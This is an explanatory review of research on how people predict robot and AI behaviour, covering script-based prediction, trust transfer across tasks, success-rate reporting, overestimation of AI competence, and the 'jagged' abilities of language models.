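Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, suggest that people often predict what others will do by assuming they follow a short script, much like a few lines of a computer program. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, a driver only needs to know what people do at crossings, not where this person is going or what they believe. On this view, an observer can assume that a robot follows a short script too.

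A method called ROTE takes a record of an agent's behaviour and has a language model write many short Python programs that might have produced it. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well each one fits what the agent did. The formula is the same as in inverse planning, with programs in place of goals. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their outputs.

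Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with people in a grid world with coloured blocks. Ten people first acted out ten behaviours, such as patrolling clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predicted the next five, and ROTE did the same. On average ROTE predicted about as well as people did. It was better at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as going up until blocked and then down. People were better at predicting behaviour with a purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and also the clockwise patrol.

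A script can also predict behaviour in a new place. After watching a machine-controlled agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in a different grid without revising its programs. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat the rival methods, including a form of inverse planning.

These results don't show that people think in scripts. Jha and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the structure of their programs matches the way people reason. Two predictors with similar scores may work quite differently, and the split between repetitive and purposeful behaviour suggests that ROTE and the participants reached their predictions in different ways.

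The robot's handling of mud shows how a script differs from the other two strategies. After watching the robot in the lane and the yard, a neighbour might conclude that it goes round mud if the detour takes no more than two extra steps and otherwise drives through. The table compares predictions for two new streets.

| New street | Inverse planning | Matching on appearance | The two-step script | What the robot does |
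|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lane, one muddy square, six extra steps to go round | drives through | goes round | drives through | drives through |
| Wide yard, three muddy squares, four extra steps to go round | goes round | drives through | drives through | goes round |

The script fails in the second case because it doesn't mention how much mud there is. The neighbour had seen only one-square patches, so had no reason to include the amount. An inverse planner can predict the detour without having seen a wider patch. If the penalty for one muddy square is at least 2 points, the penalty for three is at least 6, which is more than the penalty for the detour's four steps.

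### Coloured tiles and blood tests

Lage and colleagues studied which strategy people use to predict an agent's behaviour when nobody tells them how. They recruited 147 people online and gave each one of two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 81 tiles in five colours, gaining or losing between 10 and 100 points on four of the colours and nothing on the fifth. Participants saw what it did on 24 of the tiles and predicted which of four directions it would move in on other tiles, or whether it would stay put.

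In the other task, the agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. Each patient appeared as a chart with six bars. Participants saw 12 charts with the agent's choice written above each one (treatment A, treatment B, both or neither), then predicted the agent's choices for new charts.

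After a short practice, each participant answered nine questions and then described how they had decided. One researcher sorted the descriptions and another checked the sorting. Each participant saw one set of examples. An algorithm had chosen some sets to suit a learner who matches by similarity and others to suit a learner who infers rewards.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described similarity matching. One wrote, "Tried to match to a similar patient on the left." Only one person described anything like a purpose, suggesting that treatment A was meant to bring certain bars down. Participants did better when the examples suited the most common strategy. Those who saw examples chosen for similarity matching got 45% of the answers right, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for inferring rewards. Guessing would have given 25%.

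The mixture was different in the grid, where 27% of participants described inferring a goal, as in "The agent chooses the shortest path to the nearest blue square." Another 15% described matching, such as copying what the agent had done on tiles of the same colour. The remaining 58% gave answers too vague to classify, and several said they had guessed. The kind of examples made no difference this time. Participants scored 0.38 with one kind and 0.37 with the other, and guessing would score 0.20.

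Scores did differ greatly with the strategy people described. The 20 people who described inferring a goal scored 0.66, and the 11 who described matching scored 0.27. This is the study's best evidence that goal inference helps people extrapolate, but Lage and colleagues did not assign anyone a strategy. More careful participants may have both noticed the blue tiles and answered better for other reasons. People who had spotted the pattern would also have found it easier to describe than people who were struggling. And the agent in the grid was maximising a reward, so there was one for people to find.

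### Why people fell short of the models

Lage and colleagues had also tested two computer models on the same questions, one that matched by similarity and one that inferred rewards. When given examples chosen to suit it, each model answered between 67% and 78% of the questions correctly in the HIV task and between 78% and 100% in the grid task. People averaged less than 50% in both.

One reason is that people used features that the agent ignored. The instructions for the grid said that the agent chose its moves only by tile colour, but one participant thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen, and others looked for the direction most of the arrows pointed. In the HIV task, some participants compared the heights of the bars, while others compared the shapes they made, such as an upside-down curve. Two people who both match by similarity can therefore pick different patients as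 the most similar, and neither may have compared the measurements that determined the treatment.

The models could also take more information into account. The similarity model in the HIV task used all six measurements of every example at once, which is hard to do by eye. In the grid, the reward model worked out a value for every colour, while most of the people who inferred a goal mentioned only blue. Someone who knows that the agent heads for blue tiles but hasn't noticed that it loses 100 points on another colour will presumably fail to predict its detours around that colour, which may be why even this group got a third of the answers wrong.

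The comparison also favoured the models. Lage and colleagues picked examples and questions on which the models did well when the examples suited them, to see whether people would show the same pattern. Those scores are therefore close to the best anyone could expect, and are a poor guide to how the models would do on questions picked at random. When a model in the grid received examples meant for the other one, it scored only 0.11 or 0.22, well below people's scores with either kind. Lage and colleagues suggest that the habits that held people back in one comparison may have helped them in the other. A person who can't find a goal can copy a nearby arrow instead, while each model had only one method.

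### What decides which strategy people use?

The difference between the two tasks suggests that people infer an agent's goal when they understand what its actions do. Anyone can see that moving left takes the agent to the tile on the left, so people can easily ask where it is heading. Few people could say what an unnamed drug will do to six unnamed measurements, so they can't work out what the agent is aiming for. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity is part of the explanation. Their tasks can't isolate its effect because they also differed in what people saw, which was a full map in one and separate charts in the other.

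People also seem to favour whichever strategy is working. Charpentier and colleagues tested this in two brain-imaging experiments, the second a preregistered replication of the first (*A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, 2020). Participants learned by watching someone else, and could either copy that person's past choices or infer the person's goal. As one strategy became more reliable, they relied on it more. But they were using what they saw to make their own choices, and people who only have to predict may weigh the strategies differently.

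Seeing a behaviour repeated makes people slightly less likely to predict from goals. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 people saw a map on which someone travelled between work and home by the shorter of two routes, either twice or eight times. Then a new short cut opened. After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the traveller would take the short cut, and after eight trips 86% did. The researchers then revealed that the traveller had kept to the old route and asked why. Habit or routine came up in 43% of the explanations after two trips and in 57% after eight, so people could think of habit as an explanation but hadn't relied on it much when predicting.

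The participants probably should have relied more on habit as an explanation. Gershman and colleagues cite a virtual maze study in which most participants overlooked half of the available short cuts after nine repetitions. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 51 people directly how likely it was that a commuter called Bob would have formed a habit. The estimates rose with the number of days he had taken the same route but levelled off at around 50%, even at 100 days.

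Goals, habits and scripts can also be combined. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review models in which the observer can infer a habit, a stop on the way to a goal or a small program. They note that the more kinds of explanation a model allows, the more work it takes to search through them. That may be one reason people stay with a simple goal for as long as it fits. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, people seemed to use the kind of goal that best explained all the agents' behaviour in that experiment. They allowed for changes of mind when the paths suggested them, and for stops on the way when agents kept returning to the same place.

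### What if the robot has no goal?

Inverse planning assumes that the robot has a reward function to infer. The delivery robot on the grid has one, but many robots now learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. A policy learned this way maps camera images to actions and need not represent a penalty for crossing mud. The robot may go round a puddle in the morning and drive through it in the evening, because the light has changed and the image resembles different demonstrations. Jha and colleagues describe policies learned by imitation as brittle and prone to fit the particular places where they were trained.

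Suppose such a robot drives through one muddy square although the way round adds only two steps, and then on another street takes four extra steps to avoid one. The neighbour would infer from the first street that the penalty for mud is at most 2 points, and from the second that it is at least 4. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so no reward function is consistent with both routes and goal inference fails.

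The neighbour could put one of the rollouts down to a mistake. Or, if the second street happened to be shady, they could add a dislike of shade to the robot's reward function. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can always explain behaviour by adding goals, and that Bayes' rule limits this by making complicated goals less probable to begin with. If the neighbour adds a new dislike for every odd rollout, the theory will fit everything the robot has done without predicting what it does next. The models that explained every detour as a change of mind had the same fault.

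Yet an inferred goal can predict well even if nothing inside the robot corresponds to it, as with Dennett's intentional stance. The people who gave the demonstrations had goals, and they presumably went round mud when this was quick and through it when it wasn't. On streets like theirs, a robot that copies them well will act as if it weighed mud against distance. But predictions based on that goal are likely to fail on streets unlike those in the demonstrations, where the neighbour most needs to extrapolate. If a short cut opens that none of the demonstrators had, the robot may keep to the old route as if by habit. The commuter experiments suggest that most people would expect it to take the short cut.

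Matching by similarity is closer to how an imitating robot works, but the neighbour would have to compare situations by the same features the robot uses, which may include image details that no person would think to compare. Scripts predicted agents of this general kind fairly well. Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on simulated household helpers controlled by a language model, and it predicted their next action better than the form of inverse planning did. The test covered only which of 19 kinds of action came next. Forcing the programs into a strict set of states and transitions made the predictions much worse.

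A person might also stop looking for a goal altogether. Baker and colleagues sketch an observer who decides first whether a moving thing is pursuing goals at all and then, if it is, which ones. Enough contradictory rollouts would lead such an observer to look for an explanation other than goals. The number needed depends on the observer's initial beliefs, so someone who assumes from a picture that a robot has goals would need to see many odd detours before changing their mind.

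## How do people judge whether a robot can do a new task?

A neighbour who has learned how the delivery robot deals with mud may know which route it prefers, but not whether it could carry a glass vase up a steep ramp. The neighbour may be sure that the robot will head for the ramp but have no idea whether its wheels will grip.

This is a question about trust, and people usually have to answer it after seeing the robot do only a few other tasks.

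### How far trust spreads

Soh, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, measured how seeing a robot do one task changes people's trust in it for another. They recruited 32 people on a university campus and ran the same experiment with two machines. One was a Fetch, a real one-armed robot that either picked up objects, such as a soda bottle or a lemon, or moved around a laboratory laid out like a studio flat. The other was a simulated self-driving car, which participants watched from the driver's seat in virtual reality as it parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

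Participants first sorted each machine's 12 tasks by category and difficulty, so a "hard" task was one they considered hard themselves. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. Next they watched it attempt two others, both from the same category and level of difficulty, and rated the three tasks again. The attempts either both succeeded or both failed. The researchers had programmed the outcomes in advance and kept the failures mild. For example, the Fetch might miss the object, or the car might stop too far ahead of the parking space.

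After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in another task of the same category, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task of the other category. Trust in the driving tasks also differed more between categories than within them. One participant, who had seen the robot handle a bottle, trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes. But the demonstrations also slightly changed trust in the other category. When the robot couldn't grasp a lemon, people trusted it somewhat less to find its way to the door.

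Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Its scores correlated very strongly with their trust in tasks like the ones they had watched (0.93 to 0.94), but much less with their trust in the other category of tasks (0.5 to 0.6). So a general rating taken after a demonstration mostly reflects trust in the kind of task demonstrated.

Trust also carried over better from hard tasks to easier ones than from easy tasks to harder ones. People who had seen the Fetch succeed at a hard task trusted it almost as much with an easier one, a gap of 0.5 points. For people who had seen it succeed at an easy task, the gap between that task and a harder one was 2.0 points. The corresponding gaps for the car were 1.25 and 2.43. The paper's text swaps the two Fetch figures, giving 2.0 for the easier tasks while calling it the smaller gap. The order given here is consistent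 with the car figures, the caption of the paper's graph and *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), a summary of the same work.

Failures seemed to produce the opposite pattern. Failing an easy task seemed to reduce trust in the robot on hard tasks more than failing a hard task reduced trust on easy ones. One participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get round a stationary object would not be able to follow a moving one. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about half of the 32 participants saw failures, so this is weak evidence.

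The experiment can't show whether any of these judgements were right, because the researchers staged every outcome. For example, it can't show whether a participant who saw the Fetch place a soda bottle was right to trust it with a glass cup. It also measured what people said about tasks in which they had nothing to lose. Participants saw only two demonstrations, so the results don't show how trust changes over many trials.

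### A model of trust with a value for every task

Many earlier models of trust in robots used a single number, which went up when the robot succeeded and down when it failed. Soh and colleagues replaced this number with a function that has a value for every task. A value of 0 means the person thinks the robot is equally likely to succeed or fail at that task, and higher values mean they think success is more likely.

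Their model treats this function as a Gaussian process, which is a way of describing uncertainty about a whole function at once. For each task it gives a mean, which is the person's best guess at the value, and a variance, which measures how unsure they are. For each pair of tasks it also gives a covariance, which says how strongly learning about one should change the guess about the other. A formula called a kernel supplies the covariance:

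k(A, B) = exp(−d²)

Here *d* is the distance between tasks A and B in what Soh and colleagues call a "psychological task space", in which similar tasks lie close together. The covariance is 1 for a task with itself, 0.9 for two tasks about 0.3 apart, and 0.3 for two tasks about 1.1 apart.

When the person sees the robot attempt task A, the mean for any other task B changes as follows:

new mean(B) = old mean(B) + k(A, B) / (k(A, A) + noise variance) × (observed value − old mean(A))

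The noise variance allows for luck, since a robot may succeed once at a task that it usually fails.

Suppose the neighbour has no opinion about any task, so every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. Let the noise variance also be 1. The neighbour sees the robot carry a crate up the ramp, which counts as an observed value of 1. The mean for that task rises to 1 / (1 + 1) × 1 = 0.5. It rises only halfway to 1 because the success might have been luck. Carrying a sack up the same ramp is similar and has a covariance of 0.9 with the crate task, so its mean rises to 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. Opening a garden gate has a covariance of only 0.3 with the crate task, so its mean rises to 0.15.

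This is a simplified version. A real observation is a success or a failure rather than a number, so Soh and colleagues use a curve that turns values into probabilities of success, and they approximate the update. One observation still changes the estimates for other tasks, strongly for similar ones and weakly for the rest.

### Why success at a hard task counts for more

The kernel alone can't reproduce the finding about difficulty, because it depends only on the distance between two tasks, which is the same in both directions. If the neighbour starts with a mean of 0 for both a hard task and an easy one, success at either raises the mean for the other by 0.45.

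Soh and colleagues fixed this with the prior mean, the value a person gives a task before seeing the robot do anything. People expect a robot to do better on tasks that look easy, so those tasks should start with a higher mean. Suppose the easy task starts at 0.5 and the hard one at −0.5, with the same covariance of 0.9 between them. Success at the hard task is 1.5 above what the neighbour expected, so it raises the easy task by 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675. Success at the easy task is only 0.5 above what the neighbour expected, so it raises the hard task by 0.225. Counting a failure as −1 and converting the means into probabilities gives this table.

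| Task | Trust at the start | After a success at the other task | After a failure at the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 82% | 59% |
| Hard | 36% | 41% | 18% |

The neighbour already expected the robot to do the easy task, so seeing it succeed teaches them little. A failure at the easy task is more informative, and it lowers trust in the hard task more than a failure at the hard task lowers trust in the easy one. The evidence on failures was weaker, but it pointed in this direction.

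The researchers also tried a second way to represent people's initial beliefs. They gave the model a few imaginary past observations, one set of successes and one of failures, and let it learn from the data which tasks these should involve. The model uses the same imaginary observations for everyone, although participants who said they had experience with robots tended to trust the robots in the study more from the start.

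To compare the models, Soh and colleagues fitted each one to most participants' ratings and used it to predict the other participants' ratings. The table gives the average error, with trust rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| One trust value for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| Gaussian process, same starting value for all tasks | 0.175 | 0.208 |
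| Gaussian process with a prior mean | 0.176 | 0.197 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary past observations | 0.161 | 0.176 |

The kernel alone barely improved on a single trust value. The prior mean made no difference for household tasks and a small one for driving. The imaginary observations helped most, which suggests that how hard a task seems isn't the simple sum of its features that the prior mean uses. Adding a small neural network to correct the updates reduced the errors slightly further (to 0.158 and 0.172), which Soh and colleagues take as a sign that people don't revise their trust purely by Bayes' rule. The differences among the better models are about as large as the uncertainty in each figure, so the ranking could change with more than 32 people. The kernel helped more when the models predicted trust in tasks missing from their training data. Its error on unseen household tasks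 was 0.174, against 0.195 for a single trust value.

The model can predict people's trust only if it measures similarity as they do, and this is its weak point. It represents each task by the words in its description, using numerical codes that place words with related meanings close together. Given that the robot had got round obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted that a person's trust would be 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", which is reasonable. It also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", which is worded like "Go to the table", although no person would think the tasks were similar. Lage and colleagues' participants had a related problem, because they matched patients by features the agent ignored. People's trust is accurate only if they judge similarity in a way that fits the robot.

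### Whether it can, and whether it will

A robot delivering a vase might fail for two reasons. It might be unable to climb the ramp, or it might be able to but take a longer, bumpier route because its reward function gives no points for care. In the experiments by Soh and colleagues, people rated only the robot's ability. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked whether people keep track of both ability and intentions.

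In one experiment, 400 people recruited online worked with a simulated drone. In the first task, the drone searched for targets by taking photographs, and chose between two places that differed in weather and in the number of targets. Participants could let the drone choose or give up points to steer it themselves. Each participant had one of four drones. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in a thunderstorm, while an incapable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The capable and incapable drones each came in a daring version, which went for more targets despite the risk, and a cautious version.

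Half of the participants believed another person was choosing for the drone, although the same software made the choices in both groups. Among the 200 who knew they were dealing with a machine, 52% to 70% correctly identified which of the four types they had, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The drone's choices could hide its lack of ability. A cautious drone that flies badly picks the easy places, so it succeeds more often than a daring one that flies equally badly. Of the people with a cautious, incapable drone who thought a person was choosing the places, more than 60% took it for a highly capable one, and only 25% identified it correctly. Similarly, if the delivery robot turns back from every steep ramp, bystanders will rarely see it fail and may conclude that it could climb one.

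The drone then moved on to two new tasks, without showing any results. Mapping used the same flying skill as searching, but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy instead of between safety and risk. Fighting fires required a different skill but involved the same kind of risk. Xie and colleagues compared people's ratings of the drone in the search with their ratings in each new task. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of capability moved by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting. Ratings of its taste for risk moved by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. (The paper's sentence on risk reads as though more of the belief carried over to mapping, but by its own measure a smaller change means more transfer.)

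People therefore seem to carry the two beliefs over separately, each to the task where it applies. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small, especially for capability, and don't show that people draw a sharp line between what a robot can do and what it wants.

People were more willing to let the drone decide if they thought it was capable. The effect of how daring they thought it was depended on their own attitude to risk. People who liked risk delegated more to a drone they thought daring, while people who avoided risk delegated less. When Xie and colleagues tried to predict these decisions from overall trust alone, the fit was clearly worse. People reported more trust when they thought a person was choosing, but they didn't hand over control significantly more often.

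### Telling people the success rate

A robot could also tell people how likely it is to succeed. This matters most for robot foundation models, which turn instructions and camera images into robot actions across many tasks. An owner can ask a robot that runs on one for almost anything, including tasks nobody has tested it on.

Engineers usually report how well these robots work as a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without expertise interpret this figure. The 101 participants, recruited online, judged 16 real tasks from published tests of robot arms, most of them kitchen chores such as stacking cups or closing an oven door. The robots' average success rate was about 66%.

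Before each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate on the task
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had actually failed on a similar task

Including none, some or all of these gives 16 combinations. Each participant saw all 16, paired at random with the 16 tasks. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers drew the outcome at random according to the robot's real success rate, so a robot that had succeeded in 80% of tests had an 80% chance of succeeding in the video.

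Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' predictions from whether they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. Agreement counted as predicting success, and disagreement or a neutral answer counted as predicting failure. By this measure, participants predicted better only when they were given the robot's estimated success rate, and they were then right 61.9% of the time.

That figure is modest, since always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate. It is low partly because a "neutral" answer counted as wrong when the robot then succeeded, and partly because of chance. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time, even a person who knows this exactly will be wrong about 40% of single attempts. So the figure shows that the estimate helped, but it is a poor measure of how well people understood it.

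The estimates were also probably more accurate than a real robot's would be, because they were the success rates from the published tests, which the researchers presented as the robot's own forecast. Estimating success on an untried task is still a research problem, and a poor estimate might help less or even mislead people.

The success rate on a similar task didn't improve predictions, although 84% of participants called it useful, the highest share for any of the four kinds of information. This may be because success rates can differ widely between tasks that seem similar. In the study's example, the robot succeeded 20% of the time at moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, but 80% of the time on the similar task. Three members of the laboratory had matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require, settling disagreements by discussion. Nineteen participants said they used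 these figures only as far as the tasks seemed alike, and one said that otherwise they would "just use my gut".

Between 63% and 71% of participants called the descriptions of failures useful, and people shown one felt better informed. High success rates made people more comfortable with having the robot do the task at home, but the descriptions didn't. That is reasonable, since learning that a robot may drop a vase isn't reassuring. It does give someone a reason to stand close by, ready to catch the vase, but the study measured only predictions of success, so it could not detect this kind of benefit.

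Sheidlower and colleagues ran a short follow-up with 14 people in the lobby of a university building, where a robot arm repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf and regularly failed. Most people again called all four kinds of information useful, with no significant difference between them. Seeing the robot in person, some participants raised concerns that had not come up online, such as how much space it would take up, and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The follow-up was small and did not test people's predictions, so it is better evidence about what people want to know than about how well they judge.

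### Does one good performance make people expect too much?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that people extrapolate from robots in the wrong way. When they hear that a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the competence of a person who can perform it. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, he illustrates this with how people judge one another. A visitor to a foreign city who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger can reasonably assume that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. Likewise, anyone who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. Brooks pointed out that the image-labelling software of the time could not answer such questions.

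In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks noted that a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to teach one, except by serving as a practice opponent. He turned this argument into a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: when people see an AI system do one task, they immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related, and their estimate is usually far too high.

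Some of the examples are out of date, since current AI models can label the photograph and answer all the Frisbee questions. When setting out the law, Brooks also claimed that language models cannot reason at all, which has not held up either. But the argument is about how observers reason, so it can still hold without these examples.

The experiments support the first half of the law. Two demonstrations changed how much people trusted the robot with tasks they hadn't seen, mostly related ones. "General competence" is too strong, though, because trust fell sharply from one category of task to the next, and success at an easy task did little to make people trust the robot with a harder one. Xie and colleagues' participants could usually tell a capable drone from an incapable one after five rounds.

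The second half, that people's estimates are far too high, is harder to test. Soh and colleagues staged the outcomes, so their study can't settle it. Sheidlower and colleagues found that when people were most confident in a robot, its average estimated success rate was only about 76%. They suggest that this may be a sign of overconfidence, but it may only mean that some people call themselves confident at a 75% chance of success. One participant said that anything below 70% "felt iffy".

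Brooks also describes conditions under which people would overestimate robots more than they did in these studies. A robot may succeed partly because of people the observer doesn't see or doesn't count. Roomba owners free the machine when it gets stuck, and Brooks says that companies running delivery robots on campuses have kept people in the background to help. A bystander who sees the parcel arrive gives the robot all the credit. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks adds that a human-like body leads people to expect that the robot can do whatever a person can. The Fetch, the drone and the kitchen arms don't look much like a person, so none of these experiments tested the case that worries him most.

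His argument applies most directly to the finding about difficulty. People who saw a robot do something hard assumed that it could also do anything they considered easier. This is usually a safe inference about people. A courier who can carry a heavy crate up a steep ramp can also open a garden gate. But the delivery robot may climb the ramp easily and fail to open the gate because it has no hand to lift the latch. People's sense of which tasks go together, which researchers on language models call the human generalisation function, comes largely from knowing other people. When the order of difficulty is different for the robot, seeing it do something hard can mislead them more than seeing it do something easy.

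## Why are AI systems with uneven abilities hard to predict?

Researchers call a system's abilities "jagged" when it succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks people find easy, like the delivery robot that manages the ramp but not the gate. The word comes from studies of language models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 after giving management consultants access to GPT-4, as He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recount in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. The model did some tasks well and other, similar-looking tasks badly, and consultants who used it for the tasks it did badly could do worse than without it.

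People have uneven abilities too, but others know roughly what to expect of them. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, argue that people can learn from a few examples because they apply common sense about objects and other people to whatever they do. Machines that learn statistically rely on correlations in their training data. Two tasks that draw on the same common sense in a person may therefore rely on unrelated correlations in a machine.

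Most experiments on how people cope with AI systems' uneven abilities use language models, because a researcher can ask a language model thousands of questions and check every answer, which isn't possible with a robot arm.

### The human generalisation function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for how people get from what they have seen to what they expect. The function takes a question and the system's answer to it, and returns the person's belief that the system will get another question right. The model of trust by Soh and colleagues, which gives a value for every robot task, is a function of this kind.

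To measure how people extrapolate from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from physics and law to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

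Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs. Someone who learns that a model can answer questions about a television sitcom has no reason to think differently about its arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the answers and used it to find pairs that would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it identified the one that had about 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the answer people saw was correct did so 60% of the time.

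The researchers then ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs. It predicted that people would revise their belief in 46% of cases after seeing a wrong answer and in 32% after a right one, though nobody surveyed people about these pairs. The difference seems to depend partly on difficulty. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colours would hardly affect people's belief that the model could do advanced chemistry, but that a wrong answer would lower it. Soh and colleagues' participants seemed to reason about robots in the same way.

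### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The weaker one answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. The stronger one also answers multivariable calculus questions, but fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A person tries each model for a while and then decides what to use it for.

| Model | Can do | Person uses it for | Share of answers that are right |
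|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | arithmetic | arithmetic | 100% |
| Stronger | arithmetic, multivariable calculus | arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus, equally often | 67% |

The stronger model can do everything the weaker one can and more, but a third of its answers are wrong. The person reasonably assumed that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do simpler calculus, and so gave it those questions too.

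The stronger model is worse to have if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Suppose a person has 30 questions, ten of each of three types. They ask the stronger model all 30, and it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. They ask the weaker model only ten, and it gets all ten right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the stronger model scores 20 − 10*c* and the weaker one scores 10, so the stronger model is worse when *c* is greater than 1.

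Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect, using BERT to model the beliefs that people would have formed. They scored how well those beliefs matched what each model got right and wrong, and varied the weight given to mistakes. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, a sensible person uses a model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right. On this setting, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the small model Alpaca lowest (0.466). If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, a sensible person uses a model only when they are at least 99% sure it is right. On that setting, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

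The reversal is small. When mistakes count that heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. By the paper's formula, a score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. All eight models scored within about two points of one another, so people would have had too much faith in all of them, and GPT-4 was only slightly more misleading than the others.

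The models are also old, and the ranking is of historical interest. Vafa and colleagues prove a more general result. If one model can answer everything another can, and neither is perfect or useless, there is always some way of choosing questions, depending on which model the person has, that makes the weaker one score higher. The proof shows only that this reversal can happen. How often it happens depends on how people choose questions and on whether a model fails where they expect it to succeed. Llama-2, one of the eight models, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of the players who swapped positions in one football match, but lost track in an almost identical question.

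### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

Anthropomorphic projection is the tendency to assume that machines behave like people, for example that the same tasks are easy or hard for both. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes an observer who assumes that an agent has a single level of ability, that each task has a single level of difficulty, and that the agent is more likely to succeed the higher its ability and the easier the task. Success at a hard task and failure at an easy one are therefore the most informative results, as in the model of trust by Soh and colleagues. Examiners score standardised tests in much the same way, and this works well for people. The reasoning fails when the observer judges a machine by how hard tasks are for people, but different tasks are hard for the machine.

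Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 mathematics problems from an international school test and defined the difficulty of each as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person would.

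People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, although it didn't. The decline they expected was about half as steep as the one they expected for a human, so they did not treat ChatGPT simply as another person. On the podcast Colloquy, one of the researchers said that people overestimate AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones. As the theory predicts, participants lowered their expectations more when they saw ChatGPT fail at an easy problem than at a hard one, and raised them more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

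Another experiment shows how this affects people's decisions. The researchers sorted problems into two colours. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each choice they learned whether it had succeeded.

| Type of problem | Person succeeds | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

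Participants then assigned ten more problems of each colour to either people or the AI. Giving the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI would yield about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, while giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2. But someone who believes in a single level of ability will see the AI do far better than people on the green problems, conclude that it is more able, and expect it to do better on the blue ones too.

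For 59 participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described as something that acts. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. With the human-like version, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. This supports Malle and colleagues' argument for plainer robots, though the AI here had no body. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-use likely, and participants who made the mistake lost only about one answer in 20, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of how much they lose.

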